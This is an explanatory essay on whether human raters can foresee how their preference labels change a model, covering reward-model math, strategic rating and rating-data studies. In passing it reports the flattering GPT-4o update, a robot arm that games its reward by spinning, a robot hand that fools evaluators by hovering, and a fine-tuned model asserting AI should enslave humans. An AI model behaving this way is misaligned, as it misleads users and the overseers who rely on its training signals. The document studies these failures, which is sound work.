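# Can human raters predict what their labels will do to a model?

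## How a label changes a model, and what predicting the change involves

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, first learn to continue text. Developers then train them to answer questions in ways people find useful, and much of this later training relies on human judgment. A paid annotator reads two answers to the same question and marks the better one, or a user clicks a thumbs-up, gives a rating or corrects a paragraph. Anyone whose judgment is used in this training is a rater, and each piece of feedback is a label. The best-known method for learning from labels is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

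A label records what somebody thought of an answer, and it also changes the model a little. Raters may understand what a label records without knowing how it will change the model. Feedback legibility is the degree to which people can tell what their feedback will change in the model. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) suspect it is low. In *From Weights to Words*, they call the preferences that current methods learn "fundamentally illegible to users", who cannot inspect them or correct them when they are wrong.

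### From one comparison to a changed model

Suppose the model writes two answers, A and B, to "Why is the sky blue?", and an annotator picks A. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the usual procedure in three steps. Developers start from a language model that can already follow instructions. They collect many picks like this one and use them to fit a reward model, a second model that reads a question and an answer and outputs a single number, the score. Then they have the language model write new answers, score each one with the reward model, and adjust the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The annotator's pick affects the language model only through these scores.

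The link between picks and scores is usually the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for the chance that a person prefers one item to another. If s(A) and s(B) are the scores of the two answers, then

P(A preferred to B) = exp(s(A)) / (exp(s(A)) + exp(s(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s(A) − s(B)))).

The probability depends only on the gap between the scores. A gap of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a gap of 1 gives 0.73 and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. Adding ten points to every score leaves these probabilities unchanged. So an annotator who picks the less bad of two poor answers produces the same kind of label as one who picks the better of two excellent answers.

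To fit the scores, developers minimise the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the picks people made. They use gradient descent, which changes the reward model's internal weights in small steps, each in the direction that reduces the error fastest. Each label pushes the score gap in proportion to 1 − P, where P is the probability the reward model already gave to that pick. The same label can therefore have a large effect early in training and almost none later, when the model may already give that pick a high probability. A pick with a probability of 95% pushes the gap a tenth as hard as one with a probability of 50%.

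Direct preference optimization skips the reward model. Developers apply the same formula to the language model itself, and an answer's score measures how much more likely the model is to give that answer than it was before this stage of training. Both methods are called preference fine-tuning.

Several annotators often judge the same pair, and *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) treats merging their labels as a separate step. Majority rule removes dissenting labels before training starts, but developers can pass on the percentage of votes instead, which still reflects the dissent.

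### Thumbs, ratings and edits

Comparisons are only one format for human feedback. *Bridging the Gap* (Fernandes, Madaan and colleagues, 2023) surveys the others and how developers use them. These differences matter to anyone trying to predict what a label will do.

A thumbs-up or a star rating judges one answer without comparing it with another. Developers can use such ratings directly as rewards, or train a model to predict them and use its predictions as scores. They can also keep only the answers that people liked and train the language model to imitate those. Fernandes and colleagues point out that this last method loses whatever the model could have learned from the faults in disliked answers, because a thumbs-down only keeps an answer out of the training set. Users can't tell from the thumbs-down button which method developers are using.

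An edit gives more information because it shows where the fault is and what should replace it. Developers can train the language model on the corrected text, train a separate system to make similar corrections, or treat the original and corrected versions as a comparison in which the user preferred the correction. But when a user replaces "utilise" with "use", the edit doesn't show whether the user objected to that word, to formal words in general or to the tone of the whole answer.

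### Three questions

A rater who wanted to foresee the effect of a label would have to answer three questions.

1. What in the answer moved my own label?
2. What will the learner infer from it?
3. How will that inference combine with other people's labels and other training signals, and how will it spread to new situations?

The first question is about self-knowledge, and raters can get it wrong. A rater may believe they chose an answer for its accuracy when they chose it partly for its confident tone.

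Even a rater who knew exactly why they preferred one answer could not settle question two from that alone, because two answers differ in many ways at once. Wojtowicz and colleagues give the example of a student who chose Brown University over Penn State. People assume that the small classes mattered and never consider that Brown comes first in the alphabet. A standard Bradley–Terry learner starts without such common-sense assumptions, so every difference between two options is initially an equally plausible cause of the choice. In their experiments, the researchers represent each option as a list of 4,096 numbers.

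To answer question three, a rater would need information that no rater has: what thousands of other people chose, how developers weigh those choices against everything else in the training, and what users will ask the finished model.

### An example with two weights

An example small enough to work by hand shows the gap between the first two questions. A rater sees 100 pairs of answers and always picks the more accurate one, for that reason alone. The more accurate answer happens to be the longer one in 80 of the pairs and the shorter one in the other 20. The example uses length because longer answers often win in real rating data.

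In this example, the learner uses only these two features, with one weight for accuracy and one for length. For each pair, the difference in a feature is its value for the chosen answer minus its value for the rejected one. The accuracy difference is +1 in all 100 pairs, while the length difference is +1 in 80 and −1 in 20. The score gap for a pair is the accuracy weight times the accuracy difference plus the length weight times the length difference.

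Both weights start at zero, so the formula gives every pick a probability of 0.5, and each pair pushes each weight by half of the pair's coded difference on that feature. Averaged over the data, the push on accuracy is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, and the push on length is 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.3. One full gradient step of size 1 therefore sets the accuracy weight to 0.5 and the length weight to 0.3. If two answers are equally accurate but one is longer, their scores now differ by 0.3, and the model predicts that the longer answer wins with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−0.3)), or about 0.57, even though the rater never chose an answer for its length.

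*Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) analyses the same arrangement in image recognition. The standard example is a classifier that should tell cows from camels by their shape but is trained on images that show most cows on grass and most camels on sand. If the misleading feature agrees with the label in a share p of cases, the first training step moves the feature's weight in proportion to 2p − 1. Here 2p − 1 is 0.6, and the factor of one half from the starting probability reduces the movement to 0.3.

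More training helps in a limited way. Nagarajan and colleagues derive equations for training in very small steps. For the 80/20 pairs, the equations give the following values.

| Training | Accuracy weight | Length weight | Length ÷ accuracy | Longer of two equally accurate answers wins | Short accurate answer beats long inaccurate one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One full step of size 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
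| Small steps adding up to 10 | 1.98 | 0.68 | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Small steps adding up to 100 | 4.34 | 0.71 | 0.16 | 0.67 | 0.97 |
| Small steps adding up to 1,000 | 6.68 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.67 | above 0.99 |

The accuracy weight grows without limit, because accuracy explains every pick and a larger weight always fits a little better. The length weight levels off at half the natural logarithm of 4, or about 0.69, where the upward push from the 80 pairs balances the downward push from the 20. The ratio of the length weight to the accuracy weight therefore shrinks toward zero. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved a general version of this result in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*. When some combination of features sorts the training data perfectly, this kind of training converges in direction to the weights that separate the data by the widest margin. In the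 example, those weights use accuracy alone. They also proved that the convergence is extremely slow, and in the table it takes a hundred times as much training to bring the ratio from 0.34 down to 0.10.

Long training affects the last two columns differently. It nearly eliminates the danger that a padded wrong answer beats a short correct one. But when two answers are equally accurate, the longer one ends up winning two times in three, even though the rater gave no reason to favour either. This is more often than after the first step.

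Developers also don't usually train a reward model to its limit. According to Lambert, they commonly make a single pass through the data to avoid overfitting. A single pass contains many steps, so the top row of the table overstates the problem, but the theorem's guarantee is about a limit that real reward models don't reach.

### Errors in the labels and in the measure of accuracy

Real raters are less consistent than this one. In the experiments of *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), annotators did not notice when the researchers had swapped their preferences. The effect of such errors on the length weight depends on their pattern.

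Suppose first that the rater slips in 10% of the pairs, whatever the lengths. With plenty of data and full training, the accuracy weight stops at 2.20 and the length weight goes to zero. The accurate answer now wins 90% of the time whether it is long or short, so length adds no information, and the learner drops it altogether. Oddly, purely random slips end in a cleaner result than perfect labels do. (In a small sample, chance will still leave some weight on length.)

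Suppose instead that the rater mislabels 5% of the pairs where the accurate answer is longer and 20% of those where it is shorter, perhaps because a long wrong answer looks well researched. The overall error rate is 8%, lower than before. Yet the weights converge to about 2.17 for accuracy and 0.78 for length, and more training or data will not remove the weight on length.

A third possibility is that the rater labels every pair correctly and the error comes from the reward model, which has to estimate accuracy from the text. If its estimate of which answer is more accurate is wrong in 10% of the pairs, the weights converge to 2.20 for accuracy and 1.39 for length, and between two answers it estimates to be equally accurate, the longer wins 80% of the time. This is statistically sound, because when accuracy is hard to estimate, length is real evidence about which answer the rater picked.

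Social scientists know this problem from regression studies. In *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, Westfall and Yarkoni (2016) simulated summer days on which heat drives both ice cream sales and deaths in swimming pools. Controlling for the recorded temperature removed the link between sales and deaths, but when they controlled for people's rough ratings of how hot it felt, a spurious link remained in 92% of 10,000 simulations. Larger samples only made the false conclusion more certain. In feedback, too, collecting more comparisons does not correct for a feature that the reward model measures badly.

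### Other labels, other signals and new situations

Across the whole collection, the accurate answer was longer in 80 of the 100 pairs. Had it been longer in only 50, the first step would have left the length weight at zero. A rater who judged ten of the pairs could follow the same rule and give the same ten labels in both cases, yet the resulting models would differ. Nagarajan and colleagues found a similar effect in neural networks. They started with a balanced set of images, in which an added marker agreed with the label half the time, and then duplicated the images where it agreed until they outnumbered the rest ten to one. Networks trained on the larger set relied more on the marker, even though every image in it was also in the balanced set.

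The next step is from scores to behaviour. A small misplaced weight in the reward model does little harm on answers like those the raters saw, but the last stage of training optimises for the highest score, and the answers that get it may be very different. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this with simulated robots, using 52,326 comparisons computed from a known true reward. For a robot arm that had to reach a target, the reward model ranked 96.6% of held-out comparisons correctly. Yet the arm trained on its scores reached the target in 10% of attempts, against 83% for an arm trained on the true reward. It had learned to fold up and spin. Fast movement was weakly correlated with success in the comparisons, so the reward model gave it a slight positive weight, and the arm could raise its score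 by spinning far faster than anything in the data.

Errors in the labels made the robots' behaviour even worse, while accuracy on held-out comparisons stayed high. In the two-weight example, by contrast, random errors did no lasting damage, but that example assumes unlimited data and a learner whose only inputs are accuracy and length. Neither assumption held in Tien and colleagues' experiments. Robot arms differ greatly from chatbots, but the analogy to length is still close, because a language model can always write more.

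Preference labels are also only one part of a model's training. In Lambert's account, preference fine-tuning is now used alongside instruction tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results, such as mathematics. Developers may also add up several rewards within a single stage. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a set of reward signals whose relative weights shape the model's final behaviour. It reports that the GPT-4o update of April 2025 added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users. OpenAI withdrew the update because the model flattered its users, though each change in it had looked beneficial by itself.

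Fine-tuning can also change a model more broadly than its developers expect. Wojtowicz and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers trained a language model to write insecure computer code, and the model went on to assert that AI should enslave humans. The training used example programs rather than ratings, so the experiments show that fine-tuning can have such effects, but not how often labels cause them. Wojtowicz and colleagues explain that nothing in the way training adjusts a model's weights restricts the model to inferences that a person would find reasonable, and this applies to training on labels too.

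## Does oversight need raters who can predict? The theoretical arguments

Raters rarely have the information they would need to predict what a label will do to a model. Most training methods assume that raters report what they prefer, and a rater who can predict a label's effect has a reason to report something else. This lack of information may therefore harm oversight less than it seems to, where oversight means people's ability to notice and correct what a model does.

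### What raters lose when they cannot predict

Raters cannot avoid a bad effect that they are unable to foresee. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a hypothetical company whose chatbot helps high school students apply to college. The company asks its customers whether they like to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most customers are well off and honestly prefer other content, so training teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less. The majority benefits slightly, but poorer students may never learn how they could afford college.

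As an invented example, suppose 80% of students are well off, and that reading about the grant does each of them 1 unit of harm through annoyance but does each of the other students 20 units of good. Mentioning the grant then does 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2 units of good per student on average, yet it loses the vote by four to one. The students all answered honestly and without error, but they were asked only what they like to see. A well-off student who knew that the label would decide what poorer students see might have answered differently.

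Raters who cannot predict the effect of their labels will also struggle to notice when the model has learned the wrong thing from a label. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, describe an early experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but it looked like a grasp and the evaluators approved, so the training rewarded hovering instead of grasping. Raters who know what their approval should produce can at least check later behaviour against that expectation, although these evaluators would also have needed a camera angle that showed whether the hand was holding the ball.

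Annotators who agree to compare answers for a wage know what the work involves, but they have not meaningfully consented to the model it produces. This matters if a developer later points to them as the source of the model's values. Coyne warns of "responsibility laundering", in which a company advertises its annotators' independent judgment while keeping most of the control, so that it appears less responsible for harm.

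The consent argument is the hardest to answer because developers cannot consent on the raters' behalf, although they can test a model for bad effects and for misread labels.

### Why foresight can spoil the data

The Bradley–Terry formula treats each label as a slightly noisy report of what a person prefers. If raters choose labels for their effect on the model, the formula still produces scores, but they no longer measure preferences. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues prove in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) that two methods designed for raters who disagree give those raters a reason to lie.

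One example from Kleine Buening and colleagues has two raters and two answers. Ana cares only about sources, and Ben cares only about plain language. Answer A earns half a point on each. Answer B earns three quarters of a point for sources and nothing for plain language. If both raters are honest, the method adds up their values and picks A, by 1 point to 0.75. Now suppose Ana pretends to dislike plain language as much as Ben likes it. Their ratings for plain language cancel out, so B wins by 0.75 to 0.5. Ana gains a quarter of a point and Ben loses half a point. Kleine Buening and colleagues also show that, in the worst case, a single strategic rater can make the resulting model almost arbitrarily bad.

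Ordinary pooled training has a similar weakness. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when raters disagree and the learner has no record of who gave which label, the Bradley–Terry method ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule. Here, an answer's Borda count is the average share of comparisons it wins. Suppose three raters rank three answers A, B, C, and two rank them B, C, A. A wins 60% of its comparisons with each rival, so its count is 0.6. B wins 40% against A and 100% against C, so its count is 0.7 and it comes first. If two of A's three supporters falsely mark C above B, B's count falls to 0.5 and A wins.

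The two raters are lying about B and C, neither of which they want. To see that the lie will help them, they have to know how the learner combines comparisons and roughly what the other raters think. Such strategic feedback takes a lot of foresight, so illegible feedback gives some protection against it.

### Two ratings and an average

The incentives are easier to follow in a simpler system that averages two ratings on a scale from 0 to 100, perhaps to set how cautious a model should be. This time Ana wants the result to be 60 and Ben wants 80. If both rate honestly, the result is 70, ten points from what each of them wants.

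Now suppose both know their ratings will be averaged. Ana wants an average of 60, so she should report 120 minus Ben's rating. Ben wants 80, so he should report 160 minus Ana's. If Ben starts at 80, Ana reports 40. Ben would then like to report 120, but the scale stops at 100, so he reports 100. Ana drops to 20, and the adjustments end there, because the average is now the 60 she wants and Ben cannot go any higher. This pair of ratings is the only equilibrium, meaning the only pair where neither could do better by changing their own rating alone.

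| Who foresees the averaging | Ana's rating | Ben's rating | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 60 | 80 | 70 |
| Only Ana | 40 | 80 | 60 |
| Only Ben | 60 | 100 | 80 |
| Both | 20 | 100 | 60 |

In the last row, Ana gets the result she wants because both raters want a number above the midpoint, which leaves Ben less room to exaggerate. If they had wanted 20 and 40, they would have given ratings of 0 and 80, and the result would have been 40, the higher of the two wishes. With two strategic raters, the result is always the median of their two wishes and 50.

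Strategic rating harms the result only modestly. Ana and Ben's combined distance from what they want is 20 points in either case, but it is split evenly when they rate honestly and falls entirely on Ben when they rate strategically. The record of their views suffers more. Their real wishes differ by 20 points and their ratings by 80, so anyone who read those ratings or trained another model on them would wrongly conclude that they strongly disagree. When only one of them foresees the averaging, that person gets everything they want.

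### Rules under which honesty pays

The system could instead take the middle one of Ana's rating, Ben's rating and the fixed number 50. Honest ratings of 60 and 80 now give 60. Ben gains nothing by reporting 100, because 60 would still be in the middle, and the result is already what Ana wants. The result is the same as under strategic averaging, but the ratings are honest. A rule under which nobody can gain by lying is called strategyproof. Under such a rule, raters gain nothing by predicting the effect of their ratings, and they can lose by acting on a wrong prediction. If Ana wrongly believed that the system averages and reported 40, the result would be 50, ten points below what she would have got by being honest.

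Kleine Buening and colleagues apply this idea to preference learning. Their method estimates each rater's feature weights separately, takes the median weight for each feature, and then chooses the model's behaviour using a cautious estimate of how well it serves the raters. Raters can gain less by lying as each rater makes more comparisons. This guarantee depends on assumptions about the data and about which combinations of features the model can produce. They also prove that, without extra assumptions, any fully strategyproof method with k raters achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average benefit in the worst case.

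*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) is more encouraging about ordinary training. It proves that, in a limiting case, pooled preference training has the same overall effect as a system that answers each question as a randomly drawn rater would. In this limiting case, the training questions match the ones users will ask, and raters never accidentally pick the answer they like less. Honesty is a best strategy under the random-draw system because a rater's report matters only if the system draws that rater, who then wants it to know their real preference. This holds even for raters who don't know their odds of being drawn, as long as their reports can't change those odds.

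This result differs from the Borda result because the two analyses assume different finished models. In the random-rater analysis, if 60% of raters prefer an answer, the model gives it 60% of the time. Siththaranjan and colleagues consider a model trained to give the highest-scoring answer, so an answer with a narrow lead always wins, and a rater can benefit from a lie that reverses the lead. Today's chatbots are probably closer to the second case, because reinforcement learning pushes a model toward high scores.

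Random selection can also perform arbitrarily badly. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues prove that this can happen when a few people care intensely about something and a large majority mildly prefers the opposite. The Pell Grant students are in this position. In four sets of real choices, about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers, they found that the loss was limited because such extreme conflicts did not arise.

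### What each kind of annotator has to know

Whether a rater should think about consequences depends on what the label is for. Coyne argues that developers seldom make this clear and distinguishes three roles, which require very different amounts of foresight.

In the extension model, annotators extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to consider. They should answer as they think the designers would, and the designers can overrule them. Coyne's main example is OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT project. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they screened applicants for annotation work partly by how often the applicants agreed with them. An annotator in this role has to know what the designers would pick, while the designers are responsible for predicting how the labels will affect the model. OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update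 shows that designers can also predict wrongly.

The evidence model treats a label as independent evidence that designers should take into account even when they disagree with it. The evidence may be about a fact, such as whether a medication dosage is correct, or about a community's views, such as whether people find a phrase offensive. Annotators need to either know the subject or belong to a representative sample of the community. They do not need to predict how their labels will change the model, and acting on such predictions can make the labels less accurate. For example, if a nurse marks a correct dosage as wrong for fear that the model will give medical advice too readily, the label is false evidence about the dosage, even if the fear is reasonable.

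For labels to be evidence about preferences, raters must also have preferences to report. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) questions whether they do. In its experiments, removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Telling inconsistent raters to ignore the consequences and be honest would not make their labels much more informative.

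Under the authority model, annotators' judgments give designers a reason to act because of who the annotators are. Coyne compares them to a "mini-legislature". They must be a random or representative sample of the public, and the designers probably have to accept their authority. One of Coyne's sample questions for this role asks whether "the system should not be able to produce this output", which is a question about consequences. Annotators in this role need to foresee what their labels will do, just as legislators need some idea of what a bill will do in order to govern. The argument from consent therefore applies in full. This role also tempts annotators the most to label strategically, since they have a stake in the outcome and the power to change it.

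Coyne recommends separating these tasks, using extension for matters of style, evidence for dosages and authority for political controversies. Common instructions don't separate them. InstructGPT's annotators had to make sure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and Coyne points out that they could not tell whether to apply company policy, community standards or their own sense of those words. If some annotators read such an instruction as a request for evidence and others as a vote, training pools both kinds of label with nothing to distinguish them.

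### Raters who misjudge what the model did

Lang and Forré study a different failure of understanding, in which raters have false beliefs about what the AI did, as with the robot hand. Their theory does not include raters' expectations about what a label will do in training. They mainly ask whether a learner can infer what the raters value if it has information about their false beliefs.

The theory assumes that a rater cares about a fixed list of features. The true value of a behaviour is the sum, over the features, of how strongly each is present times how much the rater values it:

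true value = λ₁r₁ + λ₂r₂ + …

The λs are the actual strengths of the features and the rs are the rater's values, which the learner wants to find. The rating uses the same values but replaces each λ with ε, the strength the rater believes is there:

rating = ε₁r₁ + ε₂r₂ + …

A simplified version of one of their examples shows how the correction works. A rater judges computer programs by whether they are valid and whether they have a security flaw. The first program is valid but has a flaw, which the rater misses, and the rater gives it a 5. Since the rater saw only validity, validity must be worth 5. A learner can't infer anything about flaws from this rating, because a rater who missed the flaw would have given a 5 whether they hated flaws or loved them. The learner could therefore end up rewarding flaws without contradicting any of the feedback.

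Suppose a second program is just as valid and has the same flaw, but this time the rater spots it and gives the program −3. The learner can infer that the flaw is worth −8 and correct the first program's score to 5 − 8 = −3. A learner that took the ratings at face value would have two programs with the same features but different ratings, 5 and −3. If it also had a flawless valid program rated 5 for comparison, it would estimate the flaw at −4, half the true value.

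Lang and Forré prove that, in general, this kind of recovery works if the true feature strengths of every possible behaviour can be built by adding and subtracting multiples of the feature strengths the rater believed in on some occasion. In practice, the rater may often miss a kind of flaw but must sometimes notice it, and alongside varied enough combinations of other features for the learner to isolate its effect. Prior knowledge can make up for missing ratings. In another of their examples, a child rates stories that vary in four features, and four ratings are enough to recover what the child likes. If the learner already knows that children's taste for scary stories is the exact opposite of their taste for moral lessons, three ratings are enough.

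Knowing what the rater believed is the hard part. Lang and Forré loosen this requirement by proving that a broader model of the rater is enough, provided it can represent everything the exact model can and leaves no ambiguity of its own. They suggest building one from the internal representations of a capable AI model, and using a prompt or an earlier stage of training to make a second version judge more like a person. The suggestion is preliminary, and they report no experiments with it.

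If the approach worked, oversight would need less from raters, since the learner would do the correcting. But the approach depends on sincere ratings. A learner that modelled Ben as sincere would infer from his rating of 100 that he wanted 100.

### Learners that misjudge what raters are doing

People can also choose their feedback in order to teach. A learner then has to guess whether a person is teaching or acting normally. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) examines which wrong guess is worse.

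In their example, a robot watches a person walk and tries to infer whether walking on the grass is allowed. The pavement is always allowed. A person who acts literally goes where they want, so if grass is allowed they choose grass or pavement with equal probability. A person who is teaching always walks on the grass when it is allowed, to show the robot that it is. Suppose grass is forbidden half the time and the robot sees the person take the pavement. The robot puts the probability that grass is forbidden at two thirds if it assumes the person is acting literally, and at 100% if it assumes they are teaching, because a teacher would have used the grass if they could.

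That second robot may now be certain of something false if the person was acting literally. A robot that mistakes teaching for literal action reaches the right conclusion but is too cautious about it. The table gives the average squared error of the robot's probability, so lower is better.

| | Person acts literally | Person teaches |
|---|---|---|
| Robot assumes literal behaviour | 0.17 | 0.06 |
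| Robot assumes teaching | 0.25 | 0.00 |

Milli and Dragan prove that this ordering (allowing for ties) holds in every task where the person and the robot share a goal. The robot that expects teaching is the best response to a person who teaches. A literal robot does at least as well with a teacher as with a literal person, because teachers adapt their behaviour to help it. The literal robot is also the best response to a literal person. So mistaking ordinary behaviour for teaching never turns out better than mistaking teaching for ordinary behaviour.

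They then used data from an experiment in which 60 people moved through a grid of coloured tiles, some of which carried a penalty. The experimenters told some participants that another person would learn from their route and that they would earn a bonus for that person's success. As the theory predicts, assuming that people were teaching when they were acting literally was the worse mistake. But the literal robot also did slightly better with the people who were trying to teach, though not by a statistically significant margin. Part of the reason is that the teaching model better described only 70% of those who had been asked to teach. In simulations with that mix, the accuracy of the robot that expected teaching fell to 90%, while the literal robot was barely affected.

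When Milli and Dragan gave the robot a mixed model of human behaviour that fitted people's routes much more closely, the robot's guesses about the tiles did not improve. To infer a goal, a robot must estimate how much likelier an action is under one goal than another, and a model can predict actions well overall while getting that comparison wrong.

The data were routes through a grid, and the people trying to teach thought their learner was human, so the numbers do not carry over to chatbot ratings, but the logic of the proof is more general. A standard reward model is a literal learner, since it treats each pick as a report of a preference. The proof suggests that this is the safer default when developers don't know whether their raters are reporting preferences or trying to teach. The table also shows that foresight can help even when the robot is literal, since teaching cuts its error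 from 0.17 to 0.06. Milli and Dragan suggest that designers might do better to build simpler robots that people find easier to teach than robots that try to interpret the teaching.

### When foresight helps and when it hurts

The proof that teaching helps requires a shared goal, which Ana and Ben do not have. Foresight helps when raters want the same result as the other raters and the developers, and when they are right about how their labels will affect the learner. A rater who tries to teach but misunderstands how the learner works may do worse than one who just answers the question, as Ana did when she mistook a median for an average. Foresight is also valuable when the rater's job is to decide how the model should behave.

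Raters' ability to predict what their labels will do hurts when they want different results and the rule rewards exaggeration, especially if only some of them understand the rule. It also hurts when developers need the labels as evidence about something else, even if every rater means well. For example, a well-off student who votes for the Pell Grant out of concern for others improves the chatbot but makes the record of what well-off students like to read less accurate. Developers could avoid that conflict by asking separately what the student likes to see and what the chatbot should tell people.

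Keeping raters ignorant is not a dependable safeguard either. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes research on repeated auctions in which the seller adjusts the rules in response to past bids. Bidders can learn to exploit those adjustments without fully knowing how the seller makes them. Raters who repeatedly give feedback and see how the system responds might learn to exploit it in the same way.

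## Rating records: do raters know what their ratings reward?

Raters need to know what influenced their labels to predict the labels' effects, and they can be wrong about that. Researchers can look for such mistakes in public datasets that contain thousands of ratings, along with the rated answers and sometimes what the raters said they wanted.

### What people can report about their own choices

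Psychologists have argued for half a century about how well people know the causes of their own judgments. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people know them poorly. In one of their studies, 52 passers-by compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings and picked the best. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and almost everyone denied that it had influenced them when asked.

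Nisbett and Wilson's explanation is that people give reasons for a choice by judging which causes sound plausible, not by remembering how they made it. In a later experiment, participants read a job application in which the researchers had varied five details, such as whether the applicant was attractive or had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. Participants judged the applicant and then estimated how much each detail had affected their judgments. Their estimates correlated 0.94 with the real effects for intelligence, where 1 would be perfect agreement, but −0.31 for liking. Other people, who had read only a short description of each detail, made very similar estimates, which were also accurate for intelligence and inaccurate for liking.

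Critics who reanalysed that experiment found signs of self-knowledge. Nisbett and Wilson conceded that people may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish.

A stricter test has a person judge many items whose features vary. Regression then estimates how much each feature affected the judgments, and researchers can compare these weights with the ones the person reports. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) applied this test to 100 choices per person between rental homes, each described by nine attributes such as size and nearby traffic. On average, reported and estimated weights correlated 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in a study of films. Decision scientists had predicted 0.44 for the homes. Observers who saw all of a participant's choices and earned a bonus for accuracy described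 that person's weights less accurately than the participant did, so participants probably knew something about their choices that an outsider could not work out.

These participants saw the nine attributes listed, and the researchers had told them to pay attention to how they chose. An annotator comparing chatbot answers sees two blocks of text and has to notice unprompted that one is longer or sounds more confident. Nisbett and Wilson expected people to report a cause correctly when it is both noticeable and plausible. Accuracy is a plausible reason for preferring an answer, but an extra twenty words may not occur to anyone as a reason.

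### Priorities and ratings in PRISM

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 participants from 75 countries in late 2023 and asked how important various qualities of an AI model's answers were to them. Most participants then held about six conversations. Up to four models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as a number from 1 to 100. The researchers instructed the 21 models to keep answers to 50 words or fewer, partly so that length would not sway people. Afterwards, participants rated possible reasons for their favourite and commented in their own words. The reasons they gave for particular choices correlated only weakly with the priorities they had stated earlier.

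Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, examined that gap using 29,347 ratings from 1,396 of the participants. They compared each rating only with the ratings that the same person gave to other answers to the same message. This removes differences in how generously people rate and in how hard messages are to answer well. They also adjusted for which model wrote the answer and where it appeared on the screen. The table shows the change in rating associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in each feature, with the other features held constant.

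| Feature of the answer | Related quality in the survey | Change in rating (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Length | None | +5.56 |
| Similarity to the user's message | Helpfulness and relevance | +3.69 |
| Refusals and phrases such as "as an AI" | None | −2.14 |
| Lists and headings | None | +1.93 |
| Freedom from cut-offs and repetition | Good writing | +1.58 |
| Caution phrases, such as "seek medical advice" | Safety | +0.05 |

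Length had the largest weight of any feature, though the survey never mentioned it. Kirk and colleagues' word limit had not removed its effect, perhaps because the answers still varied around a median of 57 words. When answers are that short, the longer one may win because it includes a fact the other had no room for, so these ratings don't show that people would also prefer 600 words to 300.

The twelve measured features, together with the model and screen position, explained only about a quarter of the variation in ratings among answers to the same message. Later in each conversation, participants compared two answers from the same model. In those comparisons, the length effect fell to 1.84 points, and the weights from the opening round predicted which answer people preferred only 54.8% of the time, against 50% for guessing.

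Chen and colleagues found no clear evidence that people who cared more about a quality rewarded it more. On average, participants rated the importance of helpfulness and factual accuracy near 90 out of 100, and safety near 80. The researchers measured each quality with a simple calculation on the text, such as counting numbers and capitalised words as a sign of factual content. When a participant's priority for a quality was one standard deviation higher, the weight on the matching text measure was only 0.09 points higher on average, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero (p = 0.30).

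This could mean that people don't know what they reward, but the text measures were poor. Participants did not see answers with more caution phrases as safer, and they saw answers with more numbers and names as barely more factual. The near-zero weight on caution phrases therefore doesn't show that people who said they valued safety ignored safety when rating.

Chen and colleagues also replaced the text measures with a measure based on perception, the average of how factual, safe or creative other participants had found each model's answers. The link between priorities and ratings was 0.93 when they estimated it separately, and 0.85 in a statistical model that also included the text measures. People who said that factual accuracy mattered most to them gave relatively higher ratings to models that other participants found factual. When the researchers mismatched the qualities, for example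 by pairing a priority for safety with perceived creativity, the average link was close to zero (−0.06).

So participants had some idea of what they liked, but their perceptions were tied to features they hadn't named. Longer answers seemed to them more factual and broader in viewpoint, and answers with lists and headings seemed more helpful. Someone who says "I chose it because it was informative" may be describing their impression correctly without realising that length helped create it. As in the two-weight example, a reward model can then put weight on length even though the rater's reason was sincere.

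### Asking for shorter answers

Participants who wrote about length knew something about their own taste for it. Chen and colleagues searched the free comments for requests such as "keep it brief" or "more detail". They found that 7% of participants asked for shorter answers at least once and 24% asked for longer answers at least once. The more often people asked for shorter answers in their other conversations, the less they rewarded length.

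If someone had asked for shorter answers in every other conversation, their length weight would be an estimated 6.16 points lower, enough to cancel the average reward of 5.56. This extrapolates well beyond what most participants did. When the researchers used only requests from earlier conversations, the effect was smaller, at 3.50 points, but still clearly different from zero. Participants' rankings of the seven qualities in the survey added no detectable information about the length weight.

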